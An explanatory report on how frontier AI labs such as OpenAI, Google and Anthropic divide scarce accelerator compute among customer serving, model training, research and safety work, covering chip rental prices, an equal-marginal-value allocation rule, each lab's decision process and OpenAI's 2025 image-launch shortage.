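# How frontier AI labs divide scarce compute between customers, research and safety work

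## What is divided, and why there is not enough of it

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most advanced AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They all run their models on accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. People in the industry call the capacity of these chips compute, and measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or money. In any month a lab has a fixed number of accelerators, and its customers and staff ask for more than it has, so someone has to decide who gets chips and who waits.

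In spring 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" over things it could not pursue for lack of compute, and that she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute capacity. OpenAI had just scrapped Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free chips for coding and business products. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports both Friar's remarks and the Sora decision. That decision moved chips from one group of customers to another, so customers compete with each other for compute as well as with researchers.

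### The competing uses

Outsiders mostly see serving, also called inference, which is running finished models to answer people's requests. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and every token takes chip time, so the need for chips grows with traffic. According to the Hindustan Times, token use through OpenAI's API, which mostly business customers use to reach its models, rose from six billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. Much of the increase comes from agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without supervision. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, explained in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) that an agent calls the model repeatedly for a single task, so the number of people doesn't limit demand. Paying users bring in money for the chip time they use.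 Labs also serve free users, who bring in none directly, in the hope that some will subscribe.

Large training runs produce the next model. Thousands of chips process an enormous amount of data together for weeks or months, and no one else can use them during the run. Before a lab commits that much compute to a design, its researchers test changes at small scale, such as a different mix of data or a new way of rewarding the model for good answers. Each experiment uses little compute compared with a full run, but there are a great many of them, and researchers who get more chips usually find more ideas to test.

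Safety research is work that a lab classes as making models reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. It uses chips in much the same way as the lab's other work. Safety researchers train small models, experiment on large ones and run finished models on thousands of test cases, so an account that splits compute only into "research" and "serving" doesn't show how much safety research gets.

Employees' use of the models is similarly hard to classify. When a lab's engineers have a model write their code or analyze their experiments, the chips run the model as they would for a customer, but the purpose is research. Two labs that use compute identically could publish quite different splits, depending on how each one classifies this use.

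### Which chips can move between uses

A lab can run almost any of these jobs on almost any accelerator, but at very different cost. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that training can get its best value for money from Nvidia's older H100, although training is usually assumed to need the newest hardware. It reports that serving large mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks) works best on Nvidia's recent GB300 NVL72 systems, which tie 72 GPUs closely together. A lab that swaps the two jobs loses efficiency and has to weigh that loss against whatever it gains.

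Whether a cluster can switch between training and serving depends more on its network than on its chips. In a large training run, the chips have to combine their results at every step, so a slow link anywhere holds up the whole run. In serving, only the chips running the same copy of the model have to do this. Each copy runs on a few chips or a few dozen and answers its requests independently. A training cluster can therefore switch to serving customers, though some of its expensive network goes to waste, while serving machines scattered over several sites cannot take over a frontier training run. Small experiments can run nearly anywhere. SemiAnalysis noted that labs renting very large clusters have considerable influence over the storage and networking. These labs therefore decide part of how their compute will be divided years ahead, when they choose the design.

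AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year compute rentals, in blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts or more. SemiAnalysis equates those two sizes to roughly 24,000 and 48,000 GB300 GPUs. A lab with such a contract generally pays whether or not it uses the chips, so it saves little by leaving them idle. Almost all it gives up by assigning a chip-hour to one team is the work another team would have done with it. A few agreements are easier to cancel. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google on terms that let them cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese report from December 2026.

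The amount of spare capacity also varies by the hour. In March, Anthropic temporarily doubled its users' normal allowance at off-peak times to spread the load, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The offer makes sense only if some chips have spare capacity at those times. A lab can also use that capacity for experiments or safety tests that can be interrupted, but not for a large training run, which needs its chips around the clock.

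### Why new capacity is slow to arrive

Data centers can take years to build, while customer demand can appear much faster. The Information, a technology news site, called this mismatch persistent. In April 2026, J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said the main obstacles were long waits for hardware, slow construction and a shortage of electric power, because other buyers had already claimed what was available through 2026, according to a summary in The Decoder. Galabov also lists grid connections, memory chips and limited semiconductor manufacturing. By October, regulation and local political opposition were also holding up construction, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, another Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

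A shortage of one component, such as memory, can hold back whole data-center projects. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some data-center operators then delayed or abandoned projects because the returns looked too low. In August, The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reported that Nvidia's biggest customers had received notice of increases of that size from early 2027, again because of memory.

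Buyers respond by ordering early. In Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*, from October 2025, Laurent Gil, co-founder of the software firm Cast AI, said that the large cloud companies buy GPUs up to three years ahead and sell the capacity before it exists. SemiAnalysis found that by spring 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. So the chips a lab has this month mostly depend on what its executives guessed a year or more ago that demand would be now. Even with a signed deal, a lab may not get its chips on time. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Journal that developers announce data centers and then cancel them or build far less than planned.

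The faster way for a lab to get more compute is to take over chips that another company already has. The Hindustan Times article reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went to see Musk in late March 2026, and that in May Anthropic announced it would lease more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX in a deal worth up to $45 billion. This took weeks instead of years because SpaceX already controlled the capacity. But the deal added little or nothing to the world's stock of chips, so the short-run limit for the industry as a whole did not change.

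### The rule for dividing a fixed stock

Economists have a standard answer to problems of this kind. Suppose the lab has C chip-hours this month and gives x₁ of them to serving, x₂ to training, x₃ to experiments and so on, and let Vᵢ(xᵢ) stand for the value that use i produces from its allotment. The lab wants the largest total value, subject to the allotments adding up to C. At the best division,

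V₁′(x₁) = V₂′(x₂) = V₃′(x₃) = … = λ

where Vᵢ′ is the value of the last chip-hour in use i. In words, the last chip-hour yields the same in every use that gets any chips at all.

If the last chip-hour were worth $5 in experiments and $3 in serving customers, the lab would gain $2 by moving one hour from serving to experiments. Returns normally diminish as a use gets more compute, so each hour moved shrinks the gap, and the lab should keep moving hours until the two values are equal. That shared value, λ, is what one extra chip-hour would be worth to the lab, which should keep renting more chips as long as λ exceeds the rent.

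The rule compares the value of the last hour of compute in each use, rather than the average hour, so serving could produce most of a lab's total value and still deserve no additional chips. Uses with equal yields at the margin can also have unequal shares of compute. Where chips cannot move between pools, the rule applies only within each pool. A lab may then have a high λ on its training clusters and a low one on its scattered serving machines, with no easy way to even them out.

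No lab can apply this rule exactly. It sees revenue from serving customers within days, but an experiment may improve a model that goes on sale next year, or it may fail. To estimate V′ for research, an executive has to guess the chance of success, the size of the improvement and how soon rivals will match it. Sensible people will differ enormously over those guesses, and they can't settle the argument later because they never see the model the lab would have built with a different split. The rule also assumes that chips can be moved between uses a few at a time, but a large training run needs its whole block at once.

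Safety research has the same uncertainty plus a problem of incentives. Some of its benefit comes back to the lab, since customers prefer a model that behaves reliably. The rest falls on people who neither work for the lab nor buy from it. Write b for the lab's own gain from the last chip-hour of safety work and e for everyone else's. A lab that looks after its own interests stops when b has fallen to λ; from society's point of view it should continue until b + e has. If e is positive, even a lab that follows the rule perfectly will do too little safety research by the wider standard. How much too little depends on e, which nobody has measured. (Serving and ordinary research affect outsiders too, for good and ill, so a full social accounting would change λ as well.)

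### How scarce compute is now

Rents give outsiders a rough idea of what a chip-hour is worth. Several firms track them, using different methods. SemiAnalysis surveys buyers and sellers about one-year contracts. Ornn, a New York data provider, follows the spot market, where customers rent without a long commitment; Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports its October figures. In August, *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, cited figures from Silicon Data. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites figures from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for compute. In the table, the H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to the newer Blackwell.

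| Period | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Change | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 to $2.35 | up 38% | SemiAnalysis |
| February to April 2026 | Blackwell, spot | $2.75 to $4.08 | up 48% | Hindustan Times |
| January to August 2026 | H100 | just under $2 to nearly $3 | up about 50% | 聯合新聞網 |
| January to August 2026 | B200 | just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 | up 10–20% | 聯合新聞網 |
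| January to October 2026 | H200, B200, H100 | not given | up 160%, 120%, 35% | Asianet Newsable |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | B300 | $4.55 to $7.19 | up 58% | The Business Times |

The series differ widely on price levels, and for the B200 they also differ on the size of the rise, so a figure can safely be compared only with others from the same tracker. They all show prices rising, however, which is unusual because GPUs normally lose value as they age. All these trackers have some commercial interest in the market. SemiAnalysis, for example, arranges rentals, and Ornn structures financial products around GPU prices. Part of the rise also reflects higher memory prices rather than stronger demand.

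Not every developer was short of compute, even in the tight months. Semafor reported in July that Meta planned to sell spare compute to its competitors, and interpreted the plan as a sign that Meta's own models were not being used enough (*Meta cashes in on its excesses*, 2026). But when Anthropic asked Meta for chips, Meta refused for the time being, according to the unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times article.

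The chip rental market weakened in late November, at least for a while. On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews's account of the article, an executive at a company that serves models said rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent within weeks, and Ornn reported that the B200's hourly price fell 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24. At one trading event for GPU contracts, 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

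A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI startups had overcommitted, according to brokers. According to a summary of the report in 聯合新聞網, *周末鬼故事多一則？*, one well-known startup was reselling capacity despite taking in tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Another broker expected AI companies to start renting out their clusters between training runs.

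This is thin evidence that the frontier labs have enough. The sellers in these accounts are mostly startups and cloud firms, and Anthropic was still buying, having recently taken more surplus capacity from SpaceX. Price trackers showed fairly steady rents overall, so TechCrunch suspected that the wrong companies held the chips, not that demand had failed, according to 聯合新聞網. Some of the surplus came from new US restrictions, which hit Asian data centers that had counted on Chinese customers. They were trying to sell the capacity to American ones instead. Liquid Compute's B300 price fell 7 percent in about a month but remained far above its level a year earlier. Short dips have misled people before. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reports that H200 rents dropped from $7 to about $4 in three weeks in May. In October they were 160 percent above their January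 level. Cast AI had forecast a sharp decline in GPU prices in October 2025, just before they surged.

Token prices may affect how a lab divides its compute more than chip rents do. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Axios, token prices fell steeply in the autumn of 2026 under pressure from cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers' spending slowed sharply even as their use soared. If token prices fall faster than engineers can raise the number of tokens each chip produces, the last chip-hour used to serve customers earns less than before, and a lab following the equal-value rule would shift chips toward research. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether that has happened, because labs rarely publish what they earn from a chip-hour of serving.

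## Who decides the split at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

No lab can calculate how much an extra chip-hour would be worth to its research, so people have to judge it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic leave that judgment to different people. Outsiders know about the process from two podcast interviews, a company statement, accounts from a handful of former employees and a securities filing. Most of these sources describe who takes part, with much less detail on how those people weigh an experiment against a paying customer.

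### OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's procedure on a podcast in 2025, and Business Insider reported his remarks. The chief executive and the head of applications, who runs the products, decide how to split compute between research and products. Research leaders then divide the research share among their projects. A small team moves chips to new projects as old ones end.

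By Brockman's account, the chief executive and the executive in charge of products decide how much compute research gets. Research leaders don't, and only the chief executive is responsible for both research and products. Brockman may have simplified. Research leaders presumably lobby for a larger share, and a chief executive who cares most about the next model could overrule the products executive every time.

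The way labs reassign chips probably favors teams that already have them. If chips become available mainly when projects end, a new project has to wait for an old one to finish, even if the new one is better. Management can shorten the wait by canceling a project, as OpenAI did with Sora in 2026.

Brockman's account is good evidence for 2025 but weaker evidence for today, because OpenAI reorganized in 2026. He was still president in September 2026, when he gave Stratechery the interview *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, but that doesn't show whether the same two posts still control the main split.

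### Google

Google has to share its chips among more groups than the other two labs do, because it rents out chips as well as selling access to models. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, said that every TPU at Google "has three suitors". He was quoted in a May 2026 Bloomberg article, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026), that gives the fullest public account of how Google divides its chips.

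Google's search business wants TPUs for its own services, Google Cloud wants them for outside customers, including Anthropic and Meta, and Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, wants them for research and for building Gemini, Google's main family of models. Cloud's claim is unusual because much of it is already under contract. Its backlog, meaning contracted work that it hasn't yet counted as revenue, nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion. That figure covers all kinds of cloud services, but any chips it includes are already promised to customers before Google's executives divide the rest.

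Google Brain, one of the two labs that Google merged in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, used to divide chips among its researchers through an internal market. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price rose and fell with demand. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, two former Google researchers who have since founded startups, described the system to Bloomberg. Goldie said that some researchers pooled their credits so that one could use a teammate's while the teammate slept or was on vacation.

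The credits suited a lab where people chose their own projects and could run a meaningful experiment on few chips. Both conditions changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Google focused on large language models, which need far more compute, and merged Brain with DeepMind, which had always been run more from the top.

Today Google's leaders decide how to divide its compute. Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for sending compute to the most important priorities, and that the process balances current customers and users against long-term research. Google did not say in the statement who makes the decisions or what rule it uses to strike the balance. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, was a little more specific. He said that when leaders divide compute, they focus on making sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models, because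 everything else at Google depends on those models.

Even when Google DeepMind has priority for compute, its individual researchers may not. Google keeps a pool of compute for individuals, Dai said, but it is tight whenever the company is training a large model. In 2024, one such run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work. A researcher with a small project can therefore lose chips to Gemini even when customers aren't competing for them.

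Dai also said that researchers who want more compute now tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini, because leaders can see their value. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said the same pressure exists at the top labs generally, where people who join the big training run get compute and promotions, and those who don't may get no accelerators at all. Goldie complained of needing permission from about ten layers of management.

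Most of the named witnesses now run or work for AI startups, so they have reasons to make a big company sound slow. The evidence for the 2024 pause is Dai's account. But the witnesses' general account fits what Pichai says about priorities, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has described chips as a limit on research. According to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026), he said that researchers need a lot of chips to test new ideas at a large enough scale. He also blamed a few suppliers of key components. Google can't do much about those suppliers, as The Next Web pointed out, but it controls who gets its chips.

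### Anthropic

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gave the most detailed account of any lab's procedure in Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a podcast episode from May 13. His words here come from the machine transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*. Rao said he spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute.

Anthropic first decides how much compute to buy. It models a range of growth scenarios over one to two years, because small changes in the weekly growth rate compound into very different levels of demand. It then works out how much compute it would need to stay at the frontier, serve customers and let employees use its models. Rao called staying at the frontier the most important of the three. He said the company would go out of business if it bought too much compute, and could neither serve its customers nor keep up with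 its rivals if it bought too little.

When the chips arrive, Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Above the minimum, each team explains what it would do with more compute, and the group discusses the likely return on investment. Anthropic can then change the allocation fairly quickly because it has spent years on software that lets it use each of Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs for all its main kinds of work.

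The podcast's description mentions daily allocation meetings, and the host asked about a daily meeting that Anthropic had held "at one point". Rao said only that they "meet a lot" about allocation. The host also asked whether the split was roughly a third each for model development, internal use and customers. Rao described the minimum but gave no figure for it or for any of the shares. When describing the meetings, he stressed how collaborative they are, which may well be true, but he didn't name anyone who decides when two teams want the same chips.

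If Anthropic stopped its own staff from using its models, he said, it could use the compute to serve billions of dollars' worth of customers. Anthropic forgoes that revenue because it expects employees to develop the next models faster if they can use good ones.

Under the equal-value rule, the value of each use depends only on its own compute, but Rao also said that some of Anthropic's research lets it serve customers with less compute. Suppose a lab serves its customers on 100,000 chips, and its researchers find a way to get 10 percent more tokens from each chip after a month of experiments on 2,000 chips. The same traffic then needs about 91,000 chips, and the roughly 9,000 freed chips make up for the compute used in the experiments in about a week. (The numbers are invented; Rao said only that a new model can be several times as efficient as the one before.) Taking chips from such research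 to relieve a shortage in serving could make the shortage last longer.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split in its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Downing quotes the filing's description of compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". In an amended version filed on November 2, Anthropic says it manages its chips as one pool and assigns them to wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

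The S-1's wording is close to the equal-value rule, but it leaves open who measures productivity and over what period. It is also hard to reconcile with Rao's minimum, because a company that always sent chips to their most productive use would need no minimum unless it distrusted its own estimates. Anthropic may distrust its estimates, and that would be reasonable. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so the S-1's wording is probably accurate, though vague. Rao's version is more useful, but he was promoting a company that would file to sell shares five months later.

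A lab can sometimes avoid the argument by renting more compute. Anthropic had $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts, and CNN Chile lists this as a main reason for the quarter's operating loss of $567 million. Some of Anthropic's capacity also depends on what SpaceX decides. SpaceX says in its S-1, in a passage reproduced in Willison (2026), that it can use its compute for its own AI products while renting some of it to others. It was training Grok 5, its next model, at one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity. Either company can end the lease on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back if it came to value them more for Grok than for the rent.

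### Boards and safety staff

None of these accounts describes a board of directors or a safety team as having a defined vote on the split. Brockman mentioned executives, research leaders and a small operations team. Google mentioned a process, and Pichai mentioned company leaders. Rao's "each team" may include safety researchers, but if so, they make their case alongside everyone else.

Directors influence the split indirectly, by choosing the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. An independent trust generally elects most of Anthropic's directors, while the company's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters. Anthropic's board could ask for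 a minimum amount of compute for safety research, but whether it ever has is not public.

Safety researchers' access to compute depends heavily on how the lab classifies their work. If OpenAI counts it as research, their compute comes out of the share that research leaders divide, and they compete for it with people trying to make models more capable. At Anthropic, the protected minimum for model development might or might not cover safety experiments. Even if it does, they would still compete for compute with the other work it covers.

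### Ranking, prices and quotas

These companies have used three methods: executives rank the claims, researchers buy chips at an internal price, or a quota reserves some compute in advance. They mix these methods. Anthropic has a quota with ranking above it, and Google has ranking with a small pool left over for individuals.

Ranking is the only one of the three that works easily for a large training run, because someone must have the authority to take the whole block of chips from everybody else. Executives can also coordinate decisions, for example by timing a training run so that enough chips are free to serve the new model at launch.

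Executives know far less about a project than the team running it, and every team gains by overselling its work. If executives respond by discounting all promises, honest teams lose out. If they favor proposals they can easily judge, they get the behavior Dai described, with researchers choosing questions that will look sensible to management. And when the same few people rank every project and are wrong about which line of research matters, nobody else has the chips to show it.

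An internal market needs much less information at the top. Researchers don't have to persuade anyone that an experiment is worthwhile; they only have to want it more than the other things their credits could buy. If the price is p credits per chip-hour, researcher i keeps buying until

Vᵢ′(xᵢ) = μᵢp

where Vᵢ′ is the value of the last chip-hour to that researcher's work, as before, and μᵢ is what one more credit would be worth to the researcher. Everyone faces the same p. So the last chip-hour has equal value everywhere, which is what the lab wants, only if μ is also the same for everyone. With equal allowances it won't be. Someone with a brilliant idea runs out of credits early, while someone with no ideas spends the same allowance on trifles.

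Lending credits helps with this, but it leaves other researchers with less compute. Suppose 20 researchers have 100 credits each, 1,000 chip-hours are for sale this week, and 10 of the researchers are on vacation. The remaining 10 spend all their credits, so the price is one credit per chip-hour and each gets 100 hours. Now one absent researcher lends her credits to a teammate. Total spending rises to 1,100 credits and the price to 1.1. The teammate gets about 182 hours, enough for an experiment too large for one allowance, and the other nine get about 91 each. This is a good trade for the lab if the teammate has the best idea, but not if he got the extra credits merely through friendship.

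A market also doesn't settle the biggest decision, which is how much compute research gets compared with customers. Someone still has to make it by choosing how many chips to put up for sale and how many credits to hand out. Google could in principle charge its researchers what Cloud's customers pay for a TPU and give them budgets in dollars. The researchers would then see exactly what their experiments cost the company, but executives would still set the budgets. A frontier training run also needs far more compute than any individual allowance would cover, so a lab would have to give the run's managers an enormous number of credits, which amounts to ranking the run first.

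Quotas are most useful for protecting slow work from urgent work. A customer who gets error messages complains today, while a canceled experiment may have no visible effect for a year, so a company that reconsiders its compute split each week will tend to favor the customer. A guaranteed minimum prevents that and lets researchers plan a six-month project with some confidence that they will still have the chips in month five.

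Suppose the last chip-hour reserved by a minimum for model development would earn $5 serving customers, and executives judge it to be worth $3 in development. The minimum then costs the lab $2 on that hour, and is worth keeping if executives believe their $3 estimate is too low by more than $2. Rao's argument that the returns to frontier models are extremely high, especially among business customers, is a reason to believe the estimate is that low. But the argument isn't a measurement of those returns, and it could justify almost any minimum.

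If a team's quota is a fixed number of chips, its share of the total shrinks as the company grows. A fixed percentage avoids this but may give the team more chips than it can use. Chips sit idle when the team isn't ready for them unless other teams may borrow them, and the team then needs a way to get them back. The lab also has to define which work counts toward the quota. If "model development" includes adapting a finished model for one large customer, the minimum protects less research than it seems to.

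A quota also lasts only as long as the people who can change it choose to keep it. Rao said Anthropic will not go below its minimum, but he didn't describe anything that would prevent executives from lowering it. OpenAI went further in 2023 by publicly promising its Superalignment team a percentage of compute, which at least gave outsiders a number to check.

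## The view that customer traffic takes chips from research

When customers want more compute than a lab has set aside for them, the easiest place to get it is research. OpenAI's chief executive and its president have both said the company took chips from its researchers for this reason in spring 2025. Current and former Google researchers have described something similar, though it is less clear that those chips went to customers.

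### ChatGPT's image launch in March 2025

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, which it had planned to offer to free users as well as subscribers. People mostly used it to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, and these soon filled social media. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that images were far more popular than the company had expected and that free users would have to wait, according to Engadget's *OpenAI delays rollout of ChatGPT's image generator to free users*.

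By Friday, OpenAI was also restricting people who already had the tool. Altman posted that "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary rate limits, which cap each person's use over a given time, while engineers made the tool more efficient. He didn't give the new limit but said free users would soon get three images a day, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*.

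Demand kept rising, and on March 31 ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, according to *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025). After its launch in 2022, it had taken five days to reach its first million. At one point, Altman asked people to make fewer images so that his staff could sleep.

The same Monday, he warned customers to expect late releases, breakages and slow service, according to eDiscovery Today's *Capacity Issues Will Cause OpenAI Product Delays, Says Altman* (2025). He also publicly asked for GPUs in blocks of 100,000 that OpenAI could get immediately, as Investing.com reported in *OpenAI’s new releases delayed due to capacity challenges* (2025).

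More than 130 million people made over 700 million images with ChatGPT in about a week. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave these figures, which appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. That is about five images per person, or an average of more than 1,100 images per second. Free users had limited access to the tool by then, so some of the chips were serving people who paid nothing.

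Altman told Bloomberg's Emily Chang where OpenAI had found the compute. He said the company had been forced to do "a lot of unnatural things", including borrowing compute from research and slowing the release of features, according to Okemwa in *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"*. He said OpenAI didn't have hundreds of thousands of GPUs sitting idle. He had also gone through a list of planned features and realized that OpenAI couldn't launch them all as intended without more compute. He was speaking during the surge or just after it, since he referred to "this last week" in a passage Barchart quotes.

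Brockman gave the same account in a company video around the end of the year. He said OpenAI didn't have enough compute to keep the image tool going, so it made "very painful decisions to take a bunch of compute from research" and moved it to serving customers. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

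These are first-hand statements from the people who ran the company, and they agree. But both men were also arguing that OpenAI needed far more compute, and a shortage for researchers supports that argument. Gizmodo took Brockman's version as something of an excuse. Google's Gemini 3 had just impressed the industry, Altman had declared a "code red" in response, and blaming the popularity of its products made OpenAI look better for falling behind. The wish for an excuse can't be the whole explanation, because Altman had already described the transfer in the spring, months before Gemini 3.

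Neither man said how many chips moved, for how long, or which projects lost them. OpenAI's customers also bore part of the shortage, through the delay for free users and the rate limits. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether research gave up most of the compute or only a little.

### Why a training run can lose the most

A launch can hurt research more than the growth in traffic would suggest. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and can use any of them for any job. Customers use 60,000 chips during the twelve hours of day and 25,000 during the twelve hours of night. A popular launch then raises those numbers to 80,000 and 35,000.

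| Invented example, chip-hours per day | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving | 1.02 million | 1.38 million | up 35% |
| Research, if all of it can run in the gaps | 1.38 million | 1.02 million | down 26% |
| A training run that needs a constant block | 0.96 million | 0.48 million | down 50% |

The training run in the last row uses part of the research capacity in the row above it. Research as a whole loses the 360,000 chip-hours a day that serving gains. If research consists entirely of small experiments that can pause when customers arrive and resume when they leave, it loses about a quarter of its compute.

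A large training run loses half because it needs the same chips day and night, so it can only have those that are free at the busiest time. If the fleet has C chips, customers use m of them on average and p at the peak, then

research that can run in the gaps gets 24 × (C − m) chip-hours a day

a constant block gets 24 × (C − p) chip-hours a day

Before the launch, 40,000 chips were free at the busiest time, and afterwards only 20,000 were. The lab still has 65,000 free chips every night, but the training run can't use the extra 45,000 because customers will want them back in the morning.

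The busier a fleet already is, the larger the fraction of the remaining block a launch takes. A second launch of the same size would raise daytime use to 100,000 chips and leave no block free around the clock, although 55,000 chips would still be free at night. Such a lab could have a lot of spare compute on average and still be unable to train its next large model.

For the same reason, capping customer use at peak times can help training a great deal. After the first launch, a daytime limit of 70,000 chips takes 120,000 chip-hours a day from customers but gives the training run 240,000, because the run can keep the additional 10,000 chips overnight as well. The other 120,000 chip-hours come from small experiments that would have used those chips at night.

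Real fleets are less flexible, because scattered serving machines can't take over a frontier training run. If those machines have spare capacity, they can absorb the first part of a surge without affecting training. Once they are full, the lab has to turn customers away, rent more chips or take chips from a training cluster, and the arithmetic above begins to apply.

### A short surge or a lasting loss

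How much research loses also depends on how long the extra traffic lasts. In the example, the training run loses 480,000 chip-hours a day. If traffic returns to normal after three weeks, the run has lost about 10 million chip-hours and finishes ten and a half days late. If traffic stays high, every run of that size takes twice as long until the lab adds another 20,000 chips. (Both figures assume that half the chips do half the work.)

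Altman spoke of borrowing the compute, which suggests that he meant to give it back. Brockman spoke of sacrificing the future, which suggests a more lasting loss, but he named no model that came out late or worse as a result. Neither said when the researchers got their chips back.

OpenAI's release schedule is inconclusive evidence for this view. On April 4, Altman announced that GPT-5, the company's next major model, would arrive in a few months, and that two others, o3 and o4-mini, would come out in a couple of weeks. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'*, he said the schedule changed because OpenAI had found that it could make GPT-5 much better than planned, because combining its parts was harder than expected, and because the company wanted enough capacity for the demand it foresaw.

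Only the last of these reasons is about compute, and it concerns chips to serve GPT-5 after launch rather than chips to develop it. So the delay is poor evidence that the image launch held back research. The release of o3 and o4-mini is also poor evidence that the image launch did research no harm, because OpenAI had probably finished most of the work on those models before the surge.

Even if OpenAI did take a lot of compute from research, that may have been the right decision for a few weeks. People who find ChatGPT unavailable during a craze may never try it again. Most experiments can run a few weeks later, and the lab loses only the benefit of earlier results. By the equal-value rule, a temporary jump in the value of serving customers justifies a temporary transfer. The loss is much greater if the delay holds up a model that rivals are racing to build, or if another surge comes before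 research has recovered.

OpenAI's executives say the shortage never ended. Fortune (2026) reported that Sachin Katti, who oversees the company's compute, told Time in August 2026 that "if anything, we should have bought a lot more". By then OpenAI was planning beyond the original ten-gigawatt target for Stargate, its data-center program.

Future growth in traffic may also last longer than a craze for cartoons. In *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Big Technology's report on a conference appearance, Brockman estimated that perhaps 10 or 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. If a large share of ChatGPT's users start using agents for everyday work, the extra traffic won't disappear after three weeks. He predicted that the world would never have enough compute to meet demand.

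A company raising money for data centers benefits from making that prediction, and the prediction doesn't show that research is losing compute. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI also said it was expanding its capacity and bringing new sites online faster. A lab can be short of compute every month while its researchers get more of it each year.

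### The researchers who left Google

The best-known evidence from Google comes from people who quit. In summer 2025, Andrew Dai photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival companies' models could tell. Dai wanted to build AI that understood images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he couldn't get enough compute for the project at Google. He left and founded Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning. His story appears in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, the Los Angeles Times reprint of the May 2026 Bloomberg article that also described Google's allocation process.

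Anna Goldie told Bloomberg that Google offered her more compute when she was about to leave to found a company. She left anyway and started Ricursive Intelligence with Azalia Mirhoseini, another Google DeepMind researcher. The startup launched in late 2025 and has raised $335 million. Goldie wouldn't say how much compute it has, only that it is on par with what Google offered her to stay.

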